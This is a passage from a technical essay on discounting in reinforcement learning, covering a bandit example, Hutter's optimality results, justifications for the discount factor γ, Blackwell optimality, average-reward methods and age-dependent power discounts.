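Suppose all 1,700 stayed with B until the count fell by one more. Those with a bad arm would lose an average of 0.45 each in discounted reward, or 720 in total, while those with a good arm would gain an average of 2.36 each, or 236 in total. The losses exceed the gains, so leaving is better by the players' own measure.

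Without the discount, the comparison reverses. The 1,600 players with a bad arm lose a total of 800 on the extra pulls, but only once. About 75 of the other 100 never leave B again, and each earns an average of 0.3 more per step for the rest of the game. The gains catch up with the losses after 35 steps, and after 1,000 steps the group is about 21,700 ahead.

With γ = 0.9, a reward 35 steps away has a weight of only 0.025. A player who cares that little about the reward has no reason to regret leaving, but a designer who never meant to give it such a low weight has reason to regret that the player left.

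### Pareto optimality

Defenders of the Bayes-optimal player can also point to a theorem in Hutter's 2002 paper. It proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. The proof takes three steps:

1. A policy's expected value under the prior is the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments, and every weight is positive.
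2. A policy that was never worse and sometimes better would therefore have a higher average.
3. The Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest average, so no such policy exists.

The argument works for any discount whose weights have a finite sum. It also works after any history, with the posterior in place of the prior, so it covers the moment when the player leaves B.

The table applies this to the worked bandit with γ = 0.9.

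| Player leaves B at | Normalised value if B is good | Normalised value if B is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never tries B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.736 | 0.455 | 0.596 |
| −2 | 0.786 | 0.417 | **0.602** |
| −3 | 0.797 | 0.384 | 0.591 |
| never leaves B | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Each further test helps if B is good and hurts if it is bad, so no row beats another in both columns. But Pareto optimality requires little. Even a player who never tries B meets it, because any policy that tries B does worse when B is bad. Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. His stronger result is that another policy may do better in some environments, but its gains there, weighted by the prior, can't exceed its weighted losses in the others. For example, leaving at −3 instead of −2 gains 0.011 if B is good and loses 0.033 if it is bad.

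Neither result helps to choose a discount. The player with γ = 0.99, who leaves at −3, is also Pareto-optimal if we calculate values with that same γ. The theorem takes the discount as given, and the dispute is about whether the designer had good reason to choose it.

### When γ is only a device

Reinforcement learning researchers often justify γ on practical grounds. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the standard discounted model has historically been used for practical reasons, such as allowing precise theoretical statements. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, mention that discounting gives convergence guarantees for the Bellman equation. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) observes that researchers often estimate values with one discount factor and define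 the objective with another. At most one of the two can express how much the agent is supposed to care about future rewards.

Using γ in this way is risky because discounted value barely distinguishes a long loss from a permanent one. With γ = 0.9, losing 0.3 per step for 44 steps is 99% as bad, after discounting, as losing it forever. When the player weighs the reward it might lose by testing again against the benefit of finding a good arm, almost all of that benefit comes from the next 44 steps.

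### Interest

Interest is one sound reason for discounting. If a bank pays 5% a year, $100 today grows to $105 in a year, so $105 due in a year is worth $100 now. The yearly discount factor is therefore 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

The discount factor per step then depends on the length of a step. Pitis makes this point and compares it to the difference between monthly and annual interest rates. If the player pulls one arm a day and the rewards are dollars, an interest rate of 5% a year gives γ = 0.99987. The optimal player then leaves B at −6 and abandons a good arm about one time in 4,100, compared with one time in 16 for γ = 0.9. A daily γ of 0.9 would be justified only if the bank paid about 11% a day, which would turn $1 into about $50 quadrillion within a year.

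Small errors in γ also matter more as γ approaches one. In Pitis's example, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless income by more than 10%.

Interest is a reason to discount only if the agent or its owner can invest the reward. This is true of a shop's profits, but not of a number that a program gives a robot for reaching its goal.

### A chance of ending at each step

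The other common ground is that the agent may not be there to collect later rewards. Suppose that the game continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the player does. The player receives a reward t steps away only if the game continues t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. If the rewards are r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on, the expected total without any discount is

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …,

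which is the discounted sum. A player who leaves B at −2 in a game with a 10% chance of ending after each step is therefore maximising expected total reward.

In such a game, the loss from leaving a good arm stops when the game ends. The game lasts another ten pulls on average, so the player loses an average of 3 in total reward, and only about 1% of games are still going after 44 more steps. The self-optimising standard is also irrelevant, because it concerns behaviour as the number of steps grows without limit, and the game is certain to end.

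If the game never ends, the same policy is badly wrong. After 100 steps the player still acts as if there were ten pulls left on average, although a game with a 10% chance of ending at each step has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting that long. A player who has left a good arm loses an average of 0.3 at every later step, so the total loss keeps growing instead of averaging 3.

A player unsure of the chance of ending would learn about it from having lasted so long. Suppose the probability p of continuing is the same at every step but unknown, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. The probability of reaching step t is then the average of p^(t−1), which is 1/t. Seen from step 1, these are the hyperbolic weights from the first table. If low values of p are more likely beforehand, with density 2(1 − p), the probability of reaching step t is 2/(t(t + 1)). This is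 twice the quadratic discount, and the factor of 2 doesn't affect any choice.

In the second case, the player gives the game a one-in-three chance of continuing at step 1 and a five-in-six chance at step 10. The horizon grows because the player has evidence that the game is long. The player's plans also stay consistent, because surviving multiplies the weights of all later dates by the same factor. A chance of ending therefore justifies a geometric discount only if the player knows the chance and it never changes.

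### When the episode ends but the learner does not

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that faces the same task repeatedly. Each attempt, or episode, has a random length that the learner doesn't know in advance. The learner keeps its data from one episode to the next. The paper's example is an online platform whose users stay for different lengths of time.

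The expected total reward in an episode is the sum of each step's reward weighted by the probability that the episode reaches that step. These probabilities act as the discount, and they decline geometrically if the chance of ending is the same at every step.

The learning algorithm of Mandal and colleagues estimates the rules of the environment and adds a bonus to the value of actions that it has rarely tried. It then computes values backwards from a cut-off step, multiplying the value of each next step by the probability that the episode will continue. For T episodes in an environment with S states and A actions, they prove that with high probability its regret under geometric discounting is at most of the order of

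√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires at least S³A/(1 − γ)⁴ episodes. In a bandit with one state and two arms, this is 20,000 episodes for γ = 0.9 and 200 million for γ = 0.99. The bound stays the same, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner has to estimate the chance of ending from the episodes it has seen.

Regret here means the difference in discounted value between the best policy for the same discount and the learner's policy, summed over all episodes. A learner that pulled A in every episode when B was good would have a regret of 3 per episode with γ = 0.9, or 3T in total. The bound grows only with the square root of T, so it rules this out when T is large. The bonus keeps the learner testing B, and the learner can use what it learns in one episode in all the later ones.

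So even a real chance that the interaction will end may be the wrong reason to stop testing. If visits to a website end with probability 0.1 at each step but the program stays in use, γ = 0.9 correctly describes a single visit but not how long the program can use what it learns.

But the bound doesn't show that the discount itself is right. In the earlier delayed-payoff task, the best policy for γ = 0.95 doesn't wait 45 steps for ten times the income, and a learner that copies it has no regret. The bound also doesn't help a player whose single game never restarts, because T is 1 for that player.

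The regret that Mandal and colleagues define can be smaller than the learner's shortfall from a player who knows the length of each episode in advance, although they claim it can't. Suppose that episodes last one or three steps with equal probability, and the player chooses at the start between the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1. Without knowing the length, the player gets an average of 1 from either choice. A player who knows the length gets 1 in short episodes and 2 in long ones, for an average of 1.5. The best policy for the discount therefore has zero regret but falls short by 0.5 per episode. The regret bound above doesn't depend on their claim.

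### Rewards that already include the discount

Legg and Hutter remove the discount from the agent's objective. Their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence* defines an agent's intelligence by how well it does across a wide range of environments. They consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards. Any preference for early rewards is then already part of the rewards the environment gives.

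An environment of this kind could give a reward of 0.1 for a success at step 1, 0.09 at step 2, 0.081 at step 3, and so on. If the rewards from both arms in the worked bandit shrink in this way, a player who adds them up will leave B at −2, just as the player with γ = 0.9 does. The original bandit isn't in Legg and Hutter's class, because its rewards can add up to any amount.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who has the goals and an agent that pursues them. The designer discounts the rewards before giving them to the agent. The agent's plans are consistent because it maximizes a plain sum of these rewards, and the designer is clearly responsible for the time preference. If the agent gives up too early, the designer made the later rewards too small.

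### What rational preferences require

If γ expresses a preference, it should be possible to derive it from reasonable conditions on preferences. Pitis tries to do this with seven axioms. They concern choices between prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The first four axioms are standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. The other three are:

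- The agent doesn't care what a policy would do in situations that never arise.
- The agent ranks policies for the future the same way before and after taking an action, as long as it hasn't yet seen the result.
- If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Pitis also assumes that preferences don't depend on the date or on the history, unless the state includes this information.

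Now fix a state s and an action a. By the second of these conditions, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all later policies in the same way. Two such utility scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Therefore

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the policy that the agent follows afterwards and s′ is the next state. The change of zero point is the reward R, and the change of unit is the discount factor Γ.

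The axioms allow Γ to vary with the state and action. It can even be greater than 1 for some of them, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A fixed γ satisfies the axioms, but so do many other discounts, so rationality alone doesn't justify γ = 0.9.

Pitis gives an example of utilities that no fixed γ can represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50 and staying on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that change paths. Any model with a fixed γ that matches the utilities of the low path and these routes wrongly ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one.

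A fixed γ can still produce the right behaviour if the designer adjusts the rewards. Pitis proves that for every γ below 1 there is a reward function that gives the best policy and its value correctly, although it may rank other policies incorrectly. But the formula for these rewards uses the utility of the best policy from every state, so the designer would already have to know the solution to apply it directly.

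The last axiom also matters for the bandit dispute. A designer who cares only about average reward violates it, because the average depends only on the policy the agent switches to, no matter how late it switches. Pitis therefore assumes that the distant future eventually stops mattering, which a critic of discounting may reject.

Bowling and colleagues use weaker conditions that leave room for average reward. They prefer one policy to another if its expected total is at least as high from some step onwards. Their discount lies between 0 and 1, can vary with what happens, and can equal 1 at every step. They prove that preferences which satisfy their axioms determine the discount, so a designer who accepts the axioms can't choose γ for convenience and still claim that it represents the same preferences.

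### Who sets γ, and why?

The main new axiom of Bowling and colleagues suggests a way to find out what discount a designer actually wants. Take two outcomes, one better than the other, and a waiting step that would delay either of them. Offer the designer two lotteries:

- With probability q, the better outcome comes after the waiting step. Otherwise, the worse outcome comes at once.
- With probability q, the worse outcome comes after the waiting step. Otherwise, the better outcome comes at once.

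A designer with discount factor γ is indifferent when q = 1/(1 + γ). This value of q is about 53% for γ = 0.9 and 50% for γ = 1. If a designer is indifferent at 50% but builds an agent with γ = 0.9, γ is a device rather than the designer's preference, and the agent may give up on arms that the designer would want it to keep testing.

When the reason for discounting is interest or a chance of ending, the designer can check γ against facts. Suppose an operator's machine breaks down after one pull in ten on average, and the player then loses everything learned. Then γ = 0.9 is correct, and so is leaving B at −2. But if the operator moves the records to a new machine with the same two arms, the relevant chance of ending is the chance that the records stop being useful, which may be far lower.

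An engineer may also have chosen 0.9 because learning was unstable at 0.99, and would presumably switch to 0.99 if a better algorithm made learning stable there. The player that leaves B at −2 is then making a mistake by the engineer's own standard, even though leaving is optimal for a discount of 0.9.

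## Raising the discount factor towards one, or dropping it

In the worked bandit, the chance of abandoning a good arm is about 1.2(1−γ), so a designer who uses γ only as a mathematical device can make this failure rare by raising γ towards one. With γ = 0.999999, the player quits at a count of −10 and abandons a good arm about one time in a million. In many other problems, a high enough γ leaves no long-run loss.

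### Blackwell's theorem

The machine that the agent can run hard or gently is one such problem. Running it gently earns 0.6 at every step, while running it hard earns 1 and breaks it for the next step. Starting with a working machine, always running it gently is worth 0.6/(1−γ), and running it hard whenever it works is worth 1/(1−γ²). Gentle running is better when 0.6(1+γ) > 1, so when γ is above 2/3. Raising γ further does not change the choice.

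Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold of this kind. Some policy is optimal for every γ between the threshold and one. This "Blackwell-optimal" policy also earns the highest possible average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof:

1. For a fixed policy, the discounted values satisfy one linear equation per state. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
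2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is then also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. So there is a last γ below one at which two of these values cross, and after that the ranking never changes.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, the whole range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

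The case for keeping the discount is strongest when the designer knows the process and sets γ above the threshold. The agent's plans are then consistent, the Bellman equation is still a contraction, and the agent loses no average reward.

### How close is close enough?

The threshold depends on the process. If gentle running earned 0.501 instead of 0.6, the machine's threshold would rise from 0.667 to 0.996, and it approaches one as the gentle reward approaches 0.5. So no single γ is high enough even for all two-state machines.

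Raising γ until the optimal policy stops changing isn't a reliable test either. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and the rewards 0, 6 and −8 over three steps. The first option is better for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. They prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A policy that is optimal from 0.5 to 0.99 may therefore stop being optimal at 0.999.

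A designer who knows the number of states, and how finely graded the rewards and probabilities are, can calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such bound that needs no assumption about how the states are connected. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on it by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. Suppose a process has n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Then every γ above 1/(1+ρ) is high enough, where

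ρ = 1 / (4W × M^(n−1) × C)

and C is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 items, rounding down.

The table shows how far below one γ can safely be.

| Process | Bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik | Bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, with rewards rescaled to 5, 3 and 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| Any process with ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 or 1 | less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁹ or less in the worst case |

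The bound in the second row can't be improved much, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct a process that needs a γ within about 10⁻⁹ of one. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent can earn 0.5 at every step by staying where it is, or it can take a bait that pays 1. Taking the bait moves the agent one place along a chain with probability 1/10. At each of the next eight places, the agent moves on with probability 1/10 and otherwise returns to the start. The chain ends in a trap that pays nothing forever.

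Taking a bait gains the agent 0.5 immediately, with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a permanent loss of 0.5 per step. An agent with γ = 0.99999999 takes the bait every time. It falls into the trap after about 1.1 billion steps on average and earns nothing from then on.

A γ this close to one is less of an obstacle when the process is known. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming then finds the best policy in a time that grows with the number of digits in γ, not with 1/(1−γ). Learning from experience in an unknown process is harder. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods that require work growing roughly with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes learning take about a thousand times as much work.

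A designer who wants only the highest average reward can sometimes use a lower γ. Allamigeon and colleagues report a result of Zwick and Paterson that, in processes without randomness, any γ for which 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8Wn³ is high enough. With ten states and W = 1, any γ above 0.999875 meets this condition. Full Blackwell optimality can require a γ much closer to one even without randomness, because the necessary 1/(1−γ) can grow faster than any fixed power of n.

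### What a lower discount factor costs

Missing the threshold doesn't always matter much. If gentle running earns 0.501, an agent with γ = 0.99 runs the machine hard but loses only 0.001 per step. In *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*, Kakade (2001) proves a bound on the average reward of the policy that is best for a given γ. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering.

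A simple bound of the same kind follows from a link between discounted value and average reward. The normalised value at step k satisfies

V_k = (1−γ)r_k + γV_(k+1).

Solving for r_k and averaging over the first m steps gives

(r_1 + … + r_m)/m = (V_1 + … + V_m)/m + γ(V_1 − V_(m+1)) / ((1−γ)m).

The last term shrinks to zero as m grows, so the long-run average reward equals the long-run average of the normalised values, whatever γ is.

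Now let g* be the highest average reward, and compare the policy that earns it with the policy that is best for γ:

1. From every state, the discounted policy has at least as high a normalised value as the average-optimal policy.
2. The average-optimal policy's normalised value is at least g* − (1−γ)H. Here H is the most discounted reward that a bad starting state can cost it, compared with earning g* at every step.
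3. This holds in every state that the discounted policy visits, so the average of its normalised values is at least g* − (1−γ)H. By the link above, so is its average reward.

The loss is therefore at most (1−γ)H per step. For the machine with a gentle reward of 0.6, the worst starting state is a broken machine, where the agent misses one step of gentle running, so H is 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.3 and the true loss is 0.1. In the earlier task with a 45-step wait for a better income, H is at most 45. The bound is 0.045 for γ = 0.999, but it is useless for γ = 0.95, where the agent loses 0.9 per step.

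The process with the bait has no finite H, because the average-optimal policy can't recover if it starts in the trap. Planning with a γ very close to one can therefore still lose the entire income in this process. A designer who doesn't know the process usually doesn't know H or Kakade's mixing time either.

### The limit of good policies can be a bad policy

In a finite process, a designer can avoid choosing γ by taking the policy that the optimal policies approach as γ tends to one. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that this works, but it doesn't apply to bandits, because a player's beliefs can take infinitely many values.

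*Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (Kelly, 1981) studies arms that either succeed or fail, with success probabilities drawn independently from one distribution that satisfies a mild regularity condition. It shows that as γ tends to one, the optimal policy tends to the "rule of least failures", which pulls the arm that has failed least often and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes.

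A uniform prior on an arm's success rate helps explain why successes matter so little. After f failures, the probability that the arm's failure rate is below 1/N is roughly proportional to 1/N^(f+1) when N is large. An extremely patient player wants a nearly perfect arm, so one fewer failure outweighs any fixed number of extra successes.

Suppose two arms have true success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The rule keeps their numbers of failures almost equal. On average, the better arm takes five pulls to fail once, including four successes, and the worse arm takes 1.25 pulls, including 0.25 successes. The player therefore gets 4.25 successes in every 6.25 pulls, or 0.68 per pull. After many pulls, the results leave almost no doubt about which arm is better, but the player still gives the worse one a fifth of all pulls.

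No optimal player with a γ below one follows the rule forever. If a player kept pulling both arms, the arms' Gittins indices would approach 0.8 and 0.2, and the player would stop pulling the worse arm. A γ closer to one only makes the player follow the rule for longer, and in the limit the player never stops.

Kelly's theorem does not cover the worked bandit, because one of the bandit's arms is known, but the limiting policy here is even worse. At any given count, a player stays with arm B if γ is close enough to one, so the limiting policy never leaves B. Its expected reward is 0.5 per step, the same as never trying B, whereas the normalised values of the optimal policies approach 0.65 as γ approaches one.

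Hutter's example shows the same jump without any uncertainty. An agent chooses the step k at which to collect its only reward, which is worth (k−1)/k. At step k, waiting one more step is better if γ > 1 − 1/k², so the agent collects the reward at about step 1/√(1−γ).

| γ | Step at which the agent acts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.750 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.969 |
| 0.99999 | 317 | 0.997 |
| limit | never | 0 |

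Every agent in the table collects nearly all the reward except the one that follows the limiting policy. Hutter concludes that a designer who uses this approach must either fix a γ below one in advance, with no clear way to choose it, or use a finer criterion than the limit.

### Average reward without a discount

Naik and colleagues would drop the discount from the objective in continuing tasks. Discounted value compares policies only one state at a time, so a designer who wants an overall ranking has to decide how to weight the states.

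Naik and colleagues argue that weighting states by how likely the agent is to start in them gives the early part of its life too much importance, since it may never see those states again. It makes more sense to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The weighted sum then equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, by the link derived above. Since γ no longer affects the ranking of policies, they regard it as a setting of the learning algorithm and not as part of the goal.

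The table shows that this result and the machine example are both correct, although they may seem to contradict each other. In that example, an agent with γ = 0.5 runs the machine hard even though running it gently has the higher average.

| Policy, γ = 0.5 | Value when working | Value when broken | Long-run share of time broken | Weighted value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.33 | 0.67 | one half | 1.00 | 0.5 |
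| Gentle | 1.20 | 0.60 | none | 1.20 | 0.6 |

Hard running has the higher value in both states, but it spends half its time in the worse one. The agent compares policies from its present state, so it never takes this into account. Naik and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning and similar methods, which choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in each state. Changing γ changes the problem these methods solve.

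The argument is convincing when γ is only a device, but a designer who discounts because of, say, interest is right to care more about the early part of the agent's life. The weighting also assumes that every policy settles into long-run frequencies that don't depend on where it starts, which is false of any process with a trap.

### What average reward ignores

By average reward, abandoning a good arm is a mistake. A bandit player who leaves B at a count of −m has an expected average reward of

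0.65 − 0.15 × 4^(−m),

so leaving later is always better, although never leaving earns only 0.5. No quitting point is best. But the player who tests B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on achieves the full 0.65, the most that any player can expect.

So does a player who pulls A for the first million steps and only then begins these tests. If B is good, this player gives up about 300,000 in reward, which has no effect on the long-run average. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, the average ignores any reward gathered in finite time. Every policy for Hutter's agent with the single reward has an average of zero, including the policy that never collects the reward. The long-run average is therefore little help in choosing a policy for an agent that will run for a limited time.

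For finite processes there is a way to break such ties. When γ is close to one, the discounted value of a policy from a given state is

g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches one,

where g is the average reward and h is the bias, the total gained or lost along the way compared with earning g at every step. A designer can first choose the policies with the highest g, then those among them with the highest h, and continue with the smaller terms. Blackwell-optimal policies come out best at every stage, so a high γ takes account of early rewards that the average ignores.

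*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this property. In one of its examples, two policies always succeed, but one takes fewer steps on average, and a third succeeds only some of the time. The first two tie without discounting, but the one that takes fewer steps is the best of the three when γ is high enough and still below one.

Average-reward methods have had more trouble with these ties. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 overview, found that several algorithms could provably reach the highest average reward, but none could reliably find the policies that also collected the most reward on the way to a final goal state.

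The long-run average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, whose running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) makes a common assumption that rules this out and also makes the average the same from every starting state. In a finite Markov decision process, the average exists for any policy that depends only on the current state. The problem is more serious for a general agent whose environment may depend on the whole history.

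### When the two measures agree

Hutter's 2006 paper compares two limits for a single sequence of rewards, the average of the first m rewards as m grows and the normalised discounted value from step k onwards as k grows, with the discount held fixed. His main theorem is that the two limits are equal if both exist. It holds for any bounded rewards and any discount whose weights have a finite sum and never increase from one step to the next.

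The last condition is necessary. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount gives zero weight to every step with a reward of 1, the discounted value is always 0, although the average reward is one half.

For geometric discounting, the proof takes one step. In the long run, the average reward equals the average of the normalised values, so if those values converge, the average reward converges to the same limit.

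The converse is false. The alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on have an average of 1/2, but their geometric value never converges. If the rewards instead alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average is still 1/2, but the geometric value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because a fixed horizon eventually fits inside a single run. Hutter proves that a limiting average guarantees a limit for the discounted value only if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, as it does for the power discounts in the next section.

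The theorem doesn't imply that the two measures favour the same policy. In the task with the 45-step wait, an agent that refuses to wait earns 0.1 per step forever, so both limits are 0.1, while an agent that waits earns 1 per step after the wait, so both limits are 1. Both measures therefore rank waiting higher in the limit, but an agent with γ = 0.95 still refuses because it chooses by its discounted value at the first step.

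### Learning the average

An agent that maximises average reward needs a replacement for the Bellman equation. It uses

v(s) + g = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Each action's reward now counts relative to the average g, and v(s) measures how much better or worse than average a state's prospects are. For the machine, g is 0.6, and v is 0 when it is working and −0.6 when it is broken. When the machine is working, running it gently gives 0.6 on the right-hand side and running it hard gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so running it gently is better.

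Schwartz's R-learning, from 1993, was the first method to learn such values from experience. According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), it has the same structure as Q-learning but subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. The 2026 paper deals with processes whose steps take different lengths of time, where taking the ordinary mean of the steps' reward rates can give the wrong average. If an agent earns 1 in one hour and then 1 in three hours, its hourly rates are 1 and 1/3, and their ordinary mean is 0.67. But the agent has earned 2 in four hours, or 0.5 an hour, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

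Subtracting the average keeps the values small, which is useful when γ would have to be close to one. With γ = 0.9, gentle running is worth 6, and running the machine hard once and gently afterwards is worth 0.14 less. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 600 and differ by only 0.2, so an error of one part in a thousand can reverse the choice. In the average-reward equation, the two choices come to 0.6 and 0.4, with the same difference of 0.2. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes that raising γ works best when the gaps between actions are large, and that methods with shared estimates may fail when the gaps are small.

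The two approaches may be closer in practice than this suggests. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* compares methods for estimating the value of a fixed policy. As γ approaches one, the discounted method's values approach those of the average-reward method, apart from a constant. The two methods also behave similarly during learning if the part of the estimate that represents this constant is suitably scaled.

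Dropping the discount also causes mathematical problems. Adding the same number to every v(s) gives another solution, so the equation never has just one, and repeated substitution is no longer a contraction. Grand-Clément and Petrik add that a tiny change in a policy can change its average reward drastically. In the process with the bait, an agent that always stays earns 0.5 per step, but one that takes the bait even once in a million steps eventually falls into the trap, and its average is zero.

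*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) shows how the choice of measure affects results in practice. It converts soft actor-critic, a method for controlling simulated robots, to average reward. The agent subtracts a running average of its rewards, and a fall no longer ends the task. Over a million steps with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, most runs of the new version could reach a higher average reward than the original, but their total reward per episode was much lower, at less than 1,000. Since the new version earned more per step, the lower totals suggest that it fell sooner. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a fall matters to the designer, and the rewards should reflect that.

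Average-reward methods still have to explore. The 1996 overview tested R-learning in a grid world and on a simulated robot, and found it quite sensitive to how the agent explored. With some exploration strategies, R-learning settled into a suboptimal cycle of actions.

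## A discount tied to the agent's age

Average reward puts no limit on how far an agent looks ahead, but it is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite time. Hutter instead keeps the discount but ties it to the agent's age, for instance with the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)). The horizon then grows as the agent ages, and the agent's plans stay consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

The quadratic discount gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step k onwards add up to Γ_k = 1/k. Half of this total is left at step 2k, so the effective horizon at step k is k, the agent's current age. Nine-tenths of the total falls before the agent is ten times as old.

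The normalised value satisfies

V_k = r_k/(k+1) + k/(k+1) × V_(k+1).

This is the geometric formula with k/(k+1) in place of γ, a factor that is 0.5 at step 1, 0.99 at step 99 and 0.999 at step 999. The quadratic agent applies 99/100 to step 99, 100/101 to step 100 and so on, and it already applied these factors to the same steps when it was young, so its plans are consistent. An agent that used a single γ and raised it with age would make inconsistent plans, because it would apply 0.99 to the whole future at step 99 and a higher number to the same future later.

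### Discounts and their horizons

The table extends a list in Hutter's 2006 paper. The finite discount ends at step 10,000, and the power discount has ε = 0.5.

| Discount | Weight at step k | Effective horizon | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 4,951 | 4,501 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | γ^k | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 1.4√k | about 14 | about 44 |
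| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power | k^(−1−ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| Harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

The subgeometric row comes from Leike. (His table prints half the growth rate given here, but his own formula for the remaining weight leads to 1.4√k.)

Hutter recommends power discounts, and the quadratic one in particular, because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale such as m or 1/(1−γ). He adds that people aged k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

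He also has a mathematical reason, which is that with a power discount, the limit of the discounted value exists exactly when the limit of the average reward does. For example, rewards might alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s. If the runs have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the quadratic value converges to one half, like the average, because more and more runs fit inside the horizon. If the lengths double each time, the quadratic value and the average both keep swinging between about one third and two thirds. The harmonic discount has such a long horizon that its value converges to one half even when the lengths double.

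### Waiting, but not forever

Take the earlier choice between a steady income of 0.1 and a 45-step wait for an income of 1. An agent with γ = 0.95 never waits. If a quadratic agent starts the wait at step s, its plan is worth

0.1(1 − 1/s) + 1/(s + 45)

at step 1. This is 0.022 if it starts immediately and 0.1 if it never starts, but 0.1104 if it starts at step 21, which is the best choice. The agent therefore takes the small income for 20 steps and then waits. A longer wait only postpones the start. If the wait is 10,000 steps, the agent begins at about step 4,600.

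The horizon's growth has to come from weights fixed to dates, not from a cut-off that moves as the agent ages. Hutter warns that an agent can perform very poorly if at each step k it adds up its rewards until step k². In his example, the agent can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if taken at step k. An agent with the moving cut-off always sees a better reward before the cut-off, so it waits forever. An agent with quadratic discounting collects one half at step 2, as it planned from the start.

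### The theorem

Hutter's main result about learning concerns ergodic Markov decision processes. He calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so that no mistake permanently prevents the agent from reaching a state. (Leike's definition is stricter and requires every policy to reach every state.) A bandit is a very simple case, since every arm is always available.

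Suppose the true environment belongs to a finite or countable class of ergodic processes, and the prior gives each member positive weight. If the discount weights have a finite sum and the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising with probability one.

Geometric weights fail the condition because their ratio is always γ. Quadratic weights meet it because their ratio is k/(k+2), which tends to 1. The subgeometric, power and harmonic discounts also qualify, so the horizon can grow slowly as long as it grows without limit. Hutter believed the result was new even for bandits. Earlier Bayesian approaches had either fixed a lifespan in advance or used geometric discounting.

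The proof first constructs a policy that explores cheaply, and then shows that the Bayes-optimal policy must eventually do as well.

### Exploration becomes cheap

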